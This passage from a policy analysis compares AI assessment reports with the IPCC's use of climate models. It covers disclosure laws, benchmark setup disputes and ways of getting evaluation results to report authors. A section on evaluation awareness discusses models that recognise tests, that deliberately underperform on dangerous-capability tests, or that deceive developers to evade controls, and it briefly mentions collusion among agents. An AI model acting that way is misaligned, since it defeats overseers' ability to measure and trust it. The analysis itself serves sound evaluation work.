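Frontier AI developers have weaker reasons to respond than climate model developers do, and more to lose. Google and Nvidia can give away a climate model because their businesses do not depend on it, but Anthropic could not release the weights of its best model without giving away its main product. No developer would retrain a frontier model on a prescribed dataset to make a comparison cleaner. Evidence that a model can help someone make a biological weapon may also delay its release, while an implausible forecast for a warmer ocean is a research problem.

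Frontier developers also need AIMIP's main reward less, since they already have customers and attention. It might matter more to a smaller developer that wants governments to take its safety claims seriously. Developers could also adopt some of the protocol without retraining models or opening their weights, by agreeing to a common test setup, stating any departures from it and delivering their results in a common format.

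### Demand from governments

Governments can offer developers stronger reasons to cooperate. Test results help an assessment report only if they become public, and they are comparable only if developers have run similar tests.

| Scheme | What it produces | Public? | Comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | reports on models and serious incidents | mostly not | common headings, but no common test |
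| California's SB 53 | safety frameworks, summaries of risk assessments, incident reports | frameworks and summaries | no common test |
| New York's RAISE Act | safety frameworks and incident reports, from 2027 | frameworks | no common test |
| Illinois audit law (SB 315) | yearly independent audits, from 2028 | no results yet | only if auditors use common tests |
| US pre-release access | government tests of unreleased models | no | possibly, but only to officials |

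The EU's code is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they meet binding duties under the EU AI Act, which probably explains why Mistral signed it but ignored the safety survey. For each model, signatories must write a report that covers, among other things, how they intend the model to behave. They must also report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. Signatories send these documents to the EU's AI Office and have to publish summaries of their model reports only where that helps to assess or reduce a risk, so the UN panel cannot rely on seeing the documents.

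SB 53 requires a large developer that releases a new frontier model in California to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, including the results and the role of outside evaluators. The developer may remove trade secrets and sensitive security details. The AI reports can cite these summaries, but each developer chooses its own tests, so two summaries may describe quite different evaluations.

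SB 53 requires developers to report incidents to the state within 15 days. New York will allow 72 hours when its law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws count it as an incident if a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe, unless the deception occurs during a test designed to provoke it. Incident reports will therefore leave out the kind of result that a shared evaluation of deception would produce.

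*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), describes the state's law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. An auditor can check whether a company's account of its testing is true, which none of the voluntary assessments can do. But auditors usually examine one company at a time, so readers will not be able to use their findings to compare models unless the auditors agree on common tests.

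A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the federal government access to AI models up to 30 days before release, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026). This access would come closest to a shared evaluation if officials gave every company the same tests. Outsiders do not know whether the tests match, because the administration was still refusing in November to release information about the framework, The Information reported.

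The same government has also obtained promises from companies that ignore other requests. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #83* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House safety accord on 29 September 2026. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the accord as self-regulation based on independent audits and internal controls. In December, a White House task force gave frontier developers until the end of the month to hire external auditors, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Stan (2026) adds in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies set January dates for control standards and board reviews.

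The accord has no more legal force than the Hiroshima questionnaire, yet Meta and xAI signed it. The obvious difference is that the American government, unlike the OECD, can delay their products. This suggests that developers care less about whether a request is voluntary than about what the body making it could do to them later, and the UN panel can do very little.

Congress may give the American arrangements a firmer legal basis. Hashim and colleagues describe three bills under which a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations of advanced AI and could block dangerous models. One, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside the companies, while the other two would rely on independent organisations. None has become law, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to come into force. For the UN panel and the AI Safety Report, the important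 question is whether the regulator would have to publish results in a common form.

### Disclosure, testing and the effect of new laws

The indexes offer only limited evidence that reports can create demand for assessment. A company decides what to write in a questionnaire, so its willingness to fill one in does not show that it would run someone else's test on an unreleased model.

Report authors need disclosure as well as new tests. The UN panel's preliminary report mostly lacks details of test setups, which developers already have. A panel could ask developers for these details, just as the transparency index team asks about training data. The 2024 round of that index led some companies to set up internal processes for answering, so a repeated request can change how a company works even without legal force.

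Outsiders can also do some of the testing. The Future of Life Institute's grades already draw on four sets of safety benchmarks that other organisations run on companies' models. In December, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that measures whether models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The index combines four public evaluations with a new test of whether refusals hold up when a user tries common tricks. An assessment report could use such scores even if every developer ignored its questions.

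The effect of new laws on voluntary comparison is harder to judge, but they might displace it. A company that has sent its results to a regulator in confidence may feel that it has done enough, and its lawyers may not want a second version made public. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that recent laws and voluntary commitments increasingly direct disclosures "behind closed doors". Compliance work also takes time from the staff needed for voluntary comparison, and one company had already said in response to the transparency index that its team was too busy.

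However, the fall in participation in that index is not good evidence of crowding out. The researchers approached companies in April 2025, before the EU's duties took effect in August and well before SB 53 did. Companies may already have been preparing for the European rules, but the reasons that Wan and colleagues report do not include those rules.

Legal duties might instead encourage developers to contribute voluntarily to comparisons, because most of the work of answering is running the test and writing it up. Once a regulator has required both, a developer can share a copy for an assessment report with little extra effort. Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed the EU code scored slightly higher for transparency than those that had not. This is weak support, since more open companies may simply be more willing to sign, but it counts against the idea that required disclosure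 replaces voluntary disclosure.

Much depends on how each law treats publication. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish summaries that anyone can read. Results from the American pre-release tests would add to the public summaries only if officials released them or found a way to share them confidentially. The easiest request for the UN panel to make would be that developers publish a standard description of their test setup with the SB 53 summaries. Readers could then see which existing results are fairly comparable, even though developers would not have to run the same tests.

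## Whether comparable results would change what reports can conclude

If developers described their test setups in a standard way, or let one evaluator run the same test on all their models, an AI report could make comparisons that it now has to avoid. It could state which of two models did better at a task, and how much of a year's rise in scores came from the models rather than the software around them. But governments also want to know whether AI makes an attack more likely or a workforce more productive, and comparable test results would only partly answer those questions.

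### One benchmark, two rankings

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan how to win. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, introduced the test in March in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). People could solve every game, while frontier models scored under 1%.

Eight months later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, but only with a special test setup (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup.

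The setups differ mainly in what information the model retains. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, a model in the standard setup carries forward only the notes it saves. The adapted setup preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse earlier work.

Fable 5.2 also appears to have a second score. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists it at 97.72% without naming the setup, but this is presumably the adapted score because it is far above 79%. The table shows which conclusions a report could support with different combinations of these figures.

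| Scores the authors have | Sentence they could defend |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra 100% (adapted), Fable 5.2 79% (standard) | GPT-6.2 Astra can complete the test with suitable software. (These scores support no ranking.) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3%, Fable 5.2 79% (both standard) | With the same minimal software, Fable 5.2 did better at unfamiliar games. |
| GPT-6.2 Astra 100%, Fable 5.2 97.7% (probably both adapted) | With software suited to each model, both came so close to the maximum that the test barely separates them. |
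| All four | Which model leads depends on how the software handles memory. |

An author with only the first pair of scores might report a 21-point lead for OpenAI, although Anthropic leads by almost nine points in the matched standard scores. OpenAI's 2.3-point lead on the adapted setup is too small to mean much. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, an earlier OpenAI model scored from 96.7% to 99.9% on that setup, depending on how much reasoning effort the testers chose.

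Reasoning effort made far more difference on the standard setup, where the same model scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum. Two testers using the standard setup could therefore report scores about 45 points apart for the same model. A common protocol would have to specify the effort level too, or require a score at every level.

Matched setups would also correct the measured trend. The results page lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6, from July, at 7.78%, in the same column as GPT-6.2's 100%. A chart of best published scores, like the one in the UN panel's report, would show a rise of 92 points in about four months. On the standard setup, scores rose from 7.8% to 70.3%, or about 62 points. The correction is large, but progress was extremely fast on either figure, and an author could have said so without a shared evaluation. Comparable results matter more for ranking developers, or for judging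 whether a rule that applies to one of them has had any effect.

### Whether a standard setup is fair

Developers may object that a uniform setup favours whichever model suits it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) raised this objection in July. In one game, no frontier model had passed the first level with the official software, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's own.

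OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures the technical setup along with the model. ARC Prize replied that it leaves out provider-specific settings to keep the comparison fair, according to the technology news site The Decoder. They also disagreed about whether ARC Prize had connected to OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already had. If it had, leaving out provider-specific settings did not give every model an equivalent setup.

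Both had a point, and ARC Prize now publishes labeled scores from both setups. One setup compares models using the same minimal software, and the other measures how well each model does with the memory features its developer designed for it. This is a good pattern for a shared evaluation, because a report could use the difference between the two scores to show how much a model depends on its surrounding software, which neither score would reveal alone.

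Even when both scores are published, people can still choose the one they like. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* recounts that OpenAI declared the start of the era of artificial general intelligence based on GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9%, although ARC Prize had published the standard score of 62.7% the same day. ARC Prize did not claim that the model had reached general intelligence. An assessment report would be useful here even without new tests, because its authors have no product to promote and could print both scores.

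Even if evaluations used perfectly matched setups, their results would still depend on which tests were chosen. GPT-6 Astra came first on Epoch AI's combined index with 166 points, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on software engineering alone. A shared evaluation can show which model is better at a particular kind of task, but an overall ranking also depends on how much weight each task gets.

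### The model or the deployed system

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wants evaluators to test the whole deployed system, so the standard setup would not satisfy it. On that view, the adapted score is more relevant, because customers can use the memory features that the standard setup leaves out.

In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. The panel attributes the benefit partly to an existing care network, which made sure that patients got follow-up treatment. A test of the model on a set of eye scans would not have measured the network's contribution, so a country without such a network could have expected too much from the same model.

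But deployed systems are much harder to compare. One model may be used in thousands of products, each with its own tools and users, and companies keep changing those products. If one system has both a better model and better tools, a difference in results does not show whether the model or the tools were responsible. Regulators who have to decide about a model before its release have no deployed system to test.

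For misuse, the relevant system may be one that the developer never built, because an attacker will choose whatever tools work best. In a further experiment, ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra run its own code, and the model wrote maze solvers, planners and small software libraries for individual games. ARC Prize warned that these results describe the model and its tools together, and that its human testers had no such help. The experiment is therefore a poor comparison with people, but a similar one would be a good way to find out what a determined attacker could do.

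The panel is right about what a government ultimately needs to know, but it would be a mistake to stop testing models under a fixed minimal setup. CMIP's quadrupled carbon dioxide run is just as artificial, and climate scientists still learn from it. An AI report should compare models using the fixed test, judge misuse using a test that gives models strong tools, and judge benefits and everyday harms using evidence from actual deployments.

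### Climate models that ran too warm

Climate scientists already have the matched results that AI researchers lack, but AR6 still could not simply adopt them as its estimate. Climate sensitivity (the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide) ranged from 1.8 to 5.6°C across the CMIP6 models, up from a maximum of 4.7°C in CMIP5. AR6's physical-science volume gave a best estimate of 3°C, with a likely range (at least a 66% chance) of 2.5 to 4°C and a very likely range (at least a 90% chance) of 2 to 5°C.

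The report based this range on the same energy balance that scientists apply to the quadrupling run, not on a trimmed list of models. Under that balance, warming stops at T = F/λ. The report did not use the models' own sensitivities as a separate line of evidence. For a doubling of carbon dioxide, it put the initial push F at about 3.93 watts per square metre and λ, the rate at which warming restores the balance, at about 1.16 watts per square metre for each degree. These estimates drew on satellite observations, theory and detailed simulations of clouds as well as climate models. Dividing F by λ gives 3.4°C.

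This calculation allows very high values, because λ is uncertain and sits in the denominator. At the low end of its very likely range, 0.51, the sensitivity would be 3.93/0.51, or 7.7°C. The authors needed other evidence to narrow the range:

- Thermometers show that the world has warmed by about 1.1°C since the late nineteenth century. This makes a very low sensitivity implausible, but it is weaker evidence against a high one, because air pollution has hidden some of the warming.
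- Evidence from the distant past helps more at the high end. During the last ice age, for example, the world was about 5 to 7°C colder than before industrialisation, and a very sensitive climate should have cooled more.
- Some studies look across many models for an observable quantity that goes with high sensitivity, and then check its value in the real world.

Because these lines of evidence broadly agreed, the authors could justify a narrower range than the energy-balance calculation gave. For future temperatures, they combined CMIP6 projections, adjusted using observed warming, with a simple climate model calibrated to the assessed sensitivity. Averaging all the models in the CMIP6 archive gives more warming than the IPCC projects.

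The common runs were still essential because they showed which models were unusually sensitive. Scientists could then compare those models' simulations of the past with temperature records, and some matched poorly. Researchers traced part of the extra warming to clouds outside the tropics. In some models, it came from changes that made the clouds match satellite observations better but made the models' overall sensitivity less plausible. Studies that search for patterns across models would also have been impossible if each centre had run a different experiment.

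### What could stand in for observations

A shared evaluation would give AI reports the equivalent of the raw spread of results across climate models. Turning that spread into an assessed range would require evidence from outside the tests, and the available evidence is more limited than the records climate scientists have.

Field trials are the closest match because they measure how well a model does the work that a test is supposed to represent. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work, and that none met its standard for an employee, including the two with the highest scores on its capabilities index. A research organisation is an unusual employer, so the result may not apply to a bank or a hospital. But the result is a reason not to treat a high benchmark score as proof that a model can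 do a job.

Suppose last year's models completed 60% of the tasks in a shared evaluation, and a large trial found that employers accepted 30% of their work without changes. This year's models complete between 80% and 90% of them. A report could say that employers would probably accept more than 30% of the new models' work without changes, but less than 80%. It would have to express low confidence, because the relationship between test scores and accepted work may have changed. Without the shared evaluation, the report could not connect last year's trial to this year's models.

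Incident records are better for finding failures that nobody thought to test. The OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology maintain incident databases, and the European Union will require providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. But incident counts don't adjust for how much each model is used. A model with 40 recorded incidents may be safer than one with 10 if people use it ten times as much. Countries with stricter reporting rules will also appear to have more failures.

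Data on how people use AI models would supply the missing denominator, but developers hold most of it. The UN panel suggests that they could share it in anonymised, aggregated form. It also points out that no common standard exists for analysing such data while protecting privacy, and that developers cannot see what happens to open models after people download them. A standard for reporting use might help AI assessment reports as much as another common benchmark would.

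All this evidence goes out of date quickly. A field trial of an AI model may take a year, and by then the developer has often replaced the model. In climate science, a thermometer reading from 1900 still helps to test a climate model, because the physics has not changed. Some of the most serious AI risks also have no track record. Nobody can check a forecast of AI-assisted pandemics against a series of past ones, so an assessed range for that risk would rely much more on expert judgement than the IPCC's range for climate sensitivity does.

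### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a climate model, an AI model may also behave differently because it is being tested, a problem the UN panel calls evaluation awareness. A model that can also deceive could deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous capabilities, whether or not someone told it to.

A common protocol does not remove this error, which can distort a comparison even if everything else matches. Two models might each break a safety rule in 10% of real situations but never when they recognise a test. If the first recognises the test 90% of the time and the second 30%, the test would record violations in 1% of cases for the first and 7% for the second. A report might then call the first model seven times safer, when it is only better at recognising tests.

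The risk is smaller for tests like ARC-AGI-3, where developers want high scores and there is no obvious reason for a model to underperform deliberately. It is greatest for tests of honesty, obedience to safety rules and dangerous skills, which governments would most like to compare. A shared evaluation might even make matters worse if its questions became so well known that they appeared in every new model's training data. Keeping the questions private would help, but it would also make the test harder for outsiders to judge.

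Testers can check a model's written reasoning for signs that it recognized the test, if that reasoning is faithful, or check its internal activity if the developer gives them access. Until such methods are reliable, a report should treat a good score on a safety test as weaker evidence than a bad one, because breaking a rule during a test shows that the model can do so, but a model may follow every rule only because it recognized the test.

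### The seven gaps

The UN panel ends its report with seven areas in which it cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions. The last column of the table is a judgement about what a shared evaluation of frontier models would add.

| Evidence gap | What the panel finds missing | Would a shared evaluation narrow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity | whether gains on single tasks add up across an economy | slightly |
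| Labour markets | a clear picture of the effects on jobs | hardly |
| Chemical and biological misuse by non-state actors | how large the risk is, and under what conditions | yes, in part |
| Environment | standard measurement of energy, water, emissions and waste | only if it also measured resource use |
| AI supply chain | its full impacts, from mining to disposal | no |
| Governance instruments | evidence that they work in practice | in part, for rules about models |
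| Individuals and society | how personal use of AI adds up over time | slightly |

Comparable results would most clearly change what reports can conclude about misuse. The panel says that AI is progressively lowering the expertise needed to develop and deploy biological agents, but it cannot say by how much. If evaluators gave every frontier model the same tasks, with safeguards on and then off, a report could state whether all the models posed the danger or only a few, and how much the safeguards reduced it. The report still could not say how many people would attempt an attack or succeed in a real laboratory.

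For governance, repeated tests could show whether models became safer after a rule took effect. But it would be hard to attribute any improvement to the rule, because there are few frontier developers and they change many things at once. Tests could also record the energy each model uses for the same task. ARC Prize already publishes the cost of each run, but price is a poor guide to energy use, and only the developer or its data centre can measure the electricity. Such tests would not cover mining, chip production or disposal.

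Labour markets show the limits of comparable results. The panel cites a study that found a relative fall in employment of roughly 15% among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, while Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. Danes and Americans can use much the same models, so a better ranking of the models would not explain the difference, which the panel attributes to institutions. Comparable results would also do little to resolve disagreements about productivity, because forecasts diverge mostly over how quickly firms will adopt AI and what new tasks they will create.

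Closing the last gap requires studies that follow people for years. A common test could measure how readily each model flatters a user or repeats a false claim. The results would help explain harm to individuals, but not what happens to a society in which millions of people talk to such models every day.

### Weak measurement as a central problem

In its report, the UN panel treats weak measurement as a central problem. It describes evaluation as the basis for assessing AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, and calls the capacity for it "critically underdeveloped". A shared evaluation would be a minor improvement for the panel if judged by these seven gaps alone, but they are only examples. They also mostly concern AI's effects on the world rather than the systems that produce them, which are the subject of the panel's discussion of measurement.

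That discussion lists six difficulties, and a shared evaluation would help with some of them. If an independent body ran it, governments would depend less on the test data that developers choose to share. Private questions would make memorised answers less of a problem, and common rules about tools and time would make tests of AI agents easier to interpret. Deception, evaluation awareness and tests that become too easy would remain problems. ARC-AGI-3, for example, went from almost impossible to almost solved in about six months.

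A shared test of single models would also miss the risks that emerge when many agents interact, including collusion and conflict, according to the panel's report. To detect these risks, evaluators would have to put agents from several developers into the same environment, which would take more cooperation than testing each developer's model separately.

The AI Safety Report would gain more than the UN panel from a shared evaluation because it focuses on emerging risks at the frontier and covers mining and employment less. It could report how much help each model gave under the same conditions, instead of reporting that several companies could not rule out serious misuse. The UN panel covers a wider subject, and spending money on field trials and measurements of use would probably settle more of its questions than spending the same amount on another common benchmark.

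## How results could reach a report's authors

An AI report's authors can use evaluation results only if the results reach them in a form they may publish. To compare the ways this could happen, suppose an evaluator gives five developers' models the same 100 cybersecurity tasks, with the same tools, time limit and number of attempts. In each task, the model has to find and exploit a flaw in a piece of software. Model A solves 62 tasks, B 55, C 48, D 41 and E 74. The developers of A, B, C and D agree to publication, but E's developer refuses.

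Governments need E's result most, because E would be the most useful to an attacker. Leaving it out lowers the average from 56 to 51.5 and the highest score from 74 to 62, so a report that used only the published scores would understate what frontier models can do.

### Published research

CMIP results reach the IPCC through papers that journals accepted before the cut-off date. IPCC authors can cite these papers without anyone's permission, and a reader who doubts a result can repeat the analysis using the public archive.

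Under the IPCC's rules (2018), newspapers and magazines are generally not valid sources, and blogs, social media and broadcasts never are. Authors also may not cite personal communications of scientific results, so they cannot use a figure that a friend at a company mentions, even if the friend is reliable.

Authors can use unpublished documents, but these would be hard to keep secret. An author who wants to cite one must send a copy to the working group's support staff. The co-chairs must show it to any reviewer who asks, and the IPCC's secretariat keeps it after publication in case somebody alleges an error. Draft chapters are confidential during the review, but the IPCC later posts them online with the reviewers' comments and the authors' replies. If a company's confidential figure appeared in a draft, it would become public even if the authors deleted it from the final text.

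The writers of the AI reports could not work under all of these rules, because developers and evaluators announce many of their results in blog posts. The rule about reviewers would be easier to adopt, and it would protect readers from evidence that only the authors have seen.

In the example, authors who relied on published research could name four models and write that these solved between 41% and 62% of the tasks under the same conditions. They could also mention the fifth if the evaluator's paper states that another developer refused publication, and readers would then know that 62% may not be the highest score. Otherwise, the authors may never learn of the refusal. Evaluators could easily avoid this problem by announcing in advance which models they plan to test.

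### The scenario database for AR6

For AR6's third volume, on limiting climate change, IPCC authors went further and asked researchers for their data. The volume uses emissions scenarios, in which a computer model calculates how energy use, land use and emissions might develop over the coming decades. Papers often print only some of the numbers and define the same quantity in different ways. The volume's *Annex III* (Guivarch, Kriegler and colleagues, 2022) explains that a common database makes scenarios comparable, gives authors the underlying numbers and lets readers check the report's charts.

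The volume's lead authors opened four calls for data in September 2019, one each for long-term global scenarios, national and regional scenarios, buildings, and transport. The working group's co-chairs supported the calls, as did several research organisations, including the Integrated Assessment Modeling Consortium (IAMC), an association of modelling groups. The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), a research institute near Vienna, hosted the database under a cooperation agreement with the working group. IIASA (2022) also credits lead authors with extensive efforts to persuade their research communities to contribute.

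To contribute, a team registered, described its model and entered its numbers in a common template with a fixed set of variables. Each scenario had to come from a formal quantitative model and appear either in a paper that a journal had accepted by 11 October 2021 or in a report that met the IPCC's standards for other literature. The IAMC's *AR6 Scenario Explorer hosted by IIASA collects contributions from IPCC Lead Authors* gave 19 September 2020 as the closing date, but the calls stayed open until July 2021, and teams could update their entries until October. Only IPCC authors could access the database until the report came out in April 2022.

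The authors then checked whether each global scenario started with realistic present-day values. The table shows six of their eight checks, with the number of failures reported for each in Kikstra (2022), *The IPCC Sixth Assessment Report WGIII climate assessment of mitigation pathways*.

| Quantity | Reference value | Permitted difference | Scenarios that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total carbon dioxide emissions, 2019 | 44,251 million tonnes | 40% | 23 |
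| Carbon dioxide from energy and industry, 2019 | 37,646 million tonnes | 20% | 55 |
| Methane emissions, 2019 | 379 million tonnes | 20% | 139 |
| Primary energy, 2020 | 578 exajoules | 20% | 73 |
| Nuclear electricity, 2020 | 9.77 exajoules | 30% | 266 |
| Solar and wind electricity, 2020 | 8.51 exajoules | 50% | 377 |

A scenario had to pass every check for which it included a figure, but a missing figure did not count as a failure. The organisers told each team how its scenarios had done so the team could look for mistakes in its entries. The permitted differences from historical values were wide because those values were uncertain and the scenarios were mainly about later decades. According to Kikstra, the writing team set these limits by expert judgement.

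Some of the scenarios that failed were old ones from the database for the IPCC's earlier special report on 1.5°C of warming, and some of these assumed that strict climate policies had begun in 2015. Modellers had deliberately made others depart from history to show how a model behaves.

The database held 3,131 scenarios, of which 2,266 were global. Of the global scenarios, 1,686 passed the checks, and the authors could classify 1,202 of those by how much warming they would cause. To classify a scenario, they adjusted its emissions to match a common historical record, filled in missing gases using patterns from other scenarios, and ran the result through simple climate models hundreds or thousands of times. They did not fill in carbon dioxide, methane or nitrous oxide, because a wrong guess about any of these could have changed the warming estimate too much, so they left scenarios that lacked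 one of them unclassified.

The collection was large but not representative. The main comparison studies each contributed from 10 to almost 600 scenarios, and some models appeared far more often than others. The IPCC therefore warns readers not to treat the spread of results in the database as probabilities.

### The rule against doing research

The database was compatible with the IPCC's rule against doing research because outside teams had produced every scenario and each one had to appear in eligible literature. The authors collected, checked and sorted the scenarios, but they also needed new calculations to estimate the warming, and they decided which scenarios were realistic enough to use. Many scientists would call some of that work research. The data and the code for the warming estimates are public, so critics can at least repeat the analysis and see how much the results depend on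 the authors' choices.

The IPCC has kept a greater distance from the data for AR7. In February, the IPCC (2026) wrote to governments that it would not rely on a single scenarios database this time, because it wanted a broader and more diverse set of scenarios. It encouraged researchers to use databases that their own communities run. In May, it corrected news reports that had attributed a paper on CMIP's new scenarios to the IPCC. In June, its chair, Jim Skea, told a UN climate meeting that "there are no IPCC Scenarios", only published ones that the IPCC assesses, as the Pacific news service PINA reported.

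A group of scientists issued the new call for scenarios, and the Scenario Compass Initiative's *Contribution to IPCC AR7* states that it is "not issued by the IPCC". In the IPCC's *Open letter on projected futures*, AR7 authors encourage researchers to respond to the call and ask for details of relevant papers through a short survey. Contributors keep full rights to their data but have no guarantee that the authors will use it. According to the IAMC's *Call for scenario submissions to the Scenario Compass Initiative*, a team can share unpublished data with the authors and keep it from the public until a journal accepts the paper. The initiative then releases the data without waiting for the IPCC's report, which is a clear improvement on AR6.

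### A call for AI results

A call for AI results could follow the AR7 arrangement. An outside organisation such as Epoch AI would issue the call and hold the data, and the UN panel or the AI Safety Report's writers would announce that they intended to use the data. The template would have entries for the exact version of the model and the test, the tools, the computing effort, the number of attempts, whether safeguards were on, and who ran and paid for the test. Missing entries did not count as failures in AR6, but they should here, because the lack of such details is a large part of why results can't be compared now.

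The results would be harder to check, since AI has no equivalent of the known emissions of 2019. Every tester could start by running the protocol on the same openly available model, whose score several groups had already measured. If the earlier groups got about 30% and a new tester got 45%, the new tester's setup must differ in some way, and the organisers could ask about this before accepting its other results.

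AI developers also have a stronger reason than climate modellers to submit selectively. The Scenario Compass Initiative lets teams run its checks privately before deciding whether to make a scenario public. An AI developer with the same freedom could run a test ten times and submit the most flattering result. The organisers could prevent some of this by requiring testers to register each test before running it.

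In the example, the authors could print the scores of models A to D and confirm that the setups matched. The organisers would know whom they had invited, so the authors could also report that E's developer had declined. The option to share unpublished data would not help much, because it is for data on its way to publication. E probably matters too much to the result for the authors to estimate its score from other benchmarks. AR6's authors filled in missing gases in a similar way, but carbon dioxide mattered too much for them to do the same.

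### Government AI institutes

Governments could also run the tests themselves. By August 2024, ten countries and the European Union had committed to set up AI safety institutes and announced that they would form a network, according to Pouget and colleagues. In December 2025 the network took the name International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which would fit a role in supplying test results.

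The UN panel's founding resolution gives the network no formal role. One member, the UK AI Security Institute, provides much of the AI Safety Report's secretariat, but this does not commit the other institutes to anything. Pouget and colleagues considered the network as a possible host for the whole report. They thought its technical focus would protect it from political disputes, but they rated its global inclusiveness as weak because the members were few and mostly wealthy. A later paper, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), gave the institutes a smaller part. It recommended that the panel have a working group on AI capabilities and risks, which would draw on the institutes' work. The General Assembly left the panel to decide on its own working groups, so the panel could still set one up.

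To provide results for a report, the institutes would agree on a protocol. Two or more of them would run it separately on the same models and compare their results, which should expose accidental differences in their setups. They would publish the scores and the protocol in a joint paper and keep the detailed records themselves. Report authors could cite the paper like any other government document, but they would see the records only if the institutes chose to show them. An outsider could repeat the test only if the institutes released the tasks. The institutes might reasonably refuse to release cybersecurity tasks, because a task based on an unrepaired flaw would also show attackers how to exploit it.

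The authors could print more or less about E depending on how the institutes got access to it. If E is on sale, an institute can pay for access like any other customer, and it may be able to publish the score of 74 without asking the developer. The authors could then print all five scores with the models' names. If E is unreleased, or if the test requires the developer to turn off E's safeguards, the developer can require confidentiality in return for access. The institutes might then publish four scores and state that they had tested a fifth model.

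An institute that publishes a score against a developer's wishes may not get early access to the next model, so it might stay silent even where it has the right to publish. Its own government could also have reasons for silence, for example if E's developer is an important national company. A joint paper would help a little, since several governments would know the result and no single government could easily suppress it.

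### A trusted intermediary

Confidential results would be more useful if somebody could summarise them without revealing whose they were. Pouget and colleagues suggest that an intermediary could filter, aggregate and anonymise companies' data before publication, under guidelines on how it will use the information. The data could include evaluation results, figures on how widely companies have deployed their systems, and the effects they have observed.

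In the example, the evaluator or the developers would send the intermediary all five scores, with the setups and run records. The intermediary would check that the runs were comparable, keep the data and release a summary. The authors would see only the summary, and could report that five frontier models solved between 41% and 74% of the tasks, with a median of 55%. A government would learn that at least one model could solve nearly three-quarters of the tasks, but not which one.

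This protects E's developer only if the other four scores stay anonymous too. Suppose the developers of A to D publish theirs, which add up to 206. If the intermediary reports an average of 56 for all five models, anybody can work out the missing score:

5 × 56 − 206 = 74.

Readers can work out E's score just as easily from the range, because none of the published scores is as high as 74. A vaguer statement reveals less. If the intermediary says that three of the five models solved at least half the tasks, readers can infer only that E was one of the three, since they can see that A and B were and that C and D were not. But once readers have four of the scores, anything new they learn about the group of five tells them something about E.

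The intermediary would therefore have to choose between named scores for four models and anonymous scores for all five. Named scores are better for a customer or regulator deciding about a particular model. Anonymous scores are probably better for the AI Safety Report, which is mainly about what the most capable models can do. To publish them, the intermediary would need all five developers to agree before the test not to publish their own scores. A developer whose model did badly at hacking might not like that, since it could otherwise advertise the model as safer than its rivals.

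The other difficulty is trust, because neither the authors nor the public could detect an intermediary's mistake from the summary. A partial remedy would be to adapt the IPCC's rule on unpublished sources. The intermediary could let two or three of the report's reviewers inspect the records under a confidentiality agreement, then store the records so that someone could investigate an alleged error later.

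Government AI institutes could pass results on to a report's authors, but Pouget and colleagues note that institutes with regulatory powers, like the EU's AI Office, may have a different relationship with companies. Developers would presumably be more reluctant to send an alarming result to an office that could act on it. An industry body would worry developers less, but readers would have more reason to doubt its summaries.

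Morse and colleagues proposed a more direct channel, an industry council that would meet the UN panel's experts at least three times a year and comment on drafts. They argue that companies may share more if the meetings are regular. The council could tell the experts which questions to ask and warn them when a published result was out of date. But if E's developer mentioned a score at such a meeting, the score would be a personal communication, which an IPCC author could not cite. Under the proposal, the council could also add footnotes to the report if its members were unanimous, so E's developer could block one about its own model.

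### Comparing the routes

The table compares the four routes. Its entries on speed and independence are judgements, because nobody has yet tried the last three routes for frontier AI models on this scale.

| | Published research | Call for data | Government institutes | Trusted intermediary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What authors could print about model E | at most, that its developer refused | that its developer declined | its score if it is on sale; otherwise perhaps only that a test took place | a range that includes its score, without its name |
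| Speed | days for a web page, often many months for a journal | months at first, less once a template exists | depends on how quickly governments agree | slow to set up, then fairly quick |
| Independence | depends on who ran the test | the same, but the template shows who ran it | good from developers, weaker from governments | depends on who pays and who can inspect the records |
| Developer's consent | often unnecessary for released models | necessary for results that only the developer holds | necessary for unreleased models | necessary from every developer |
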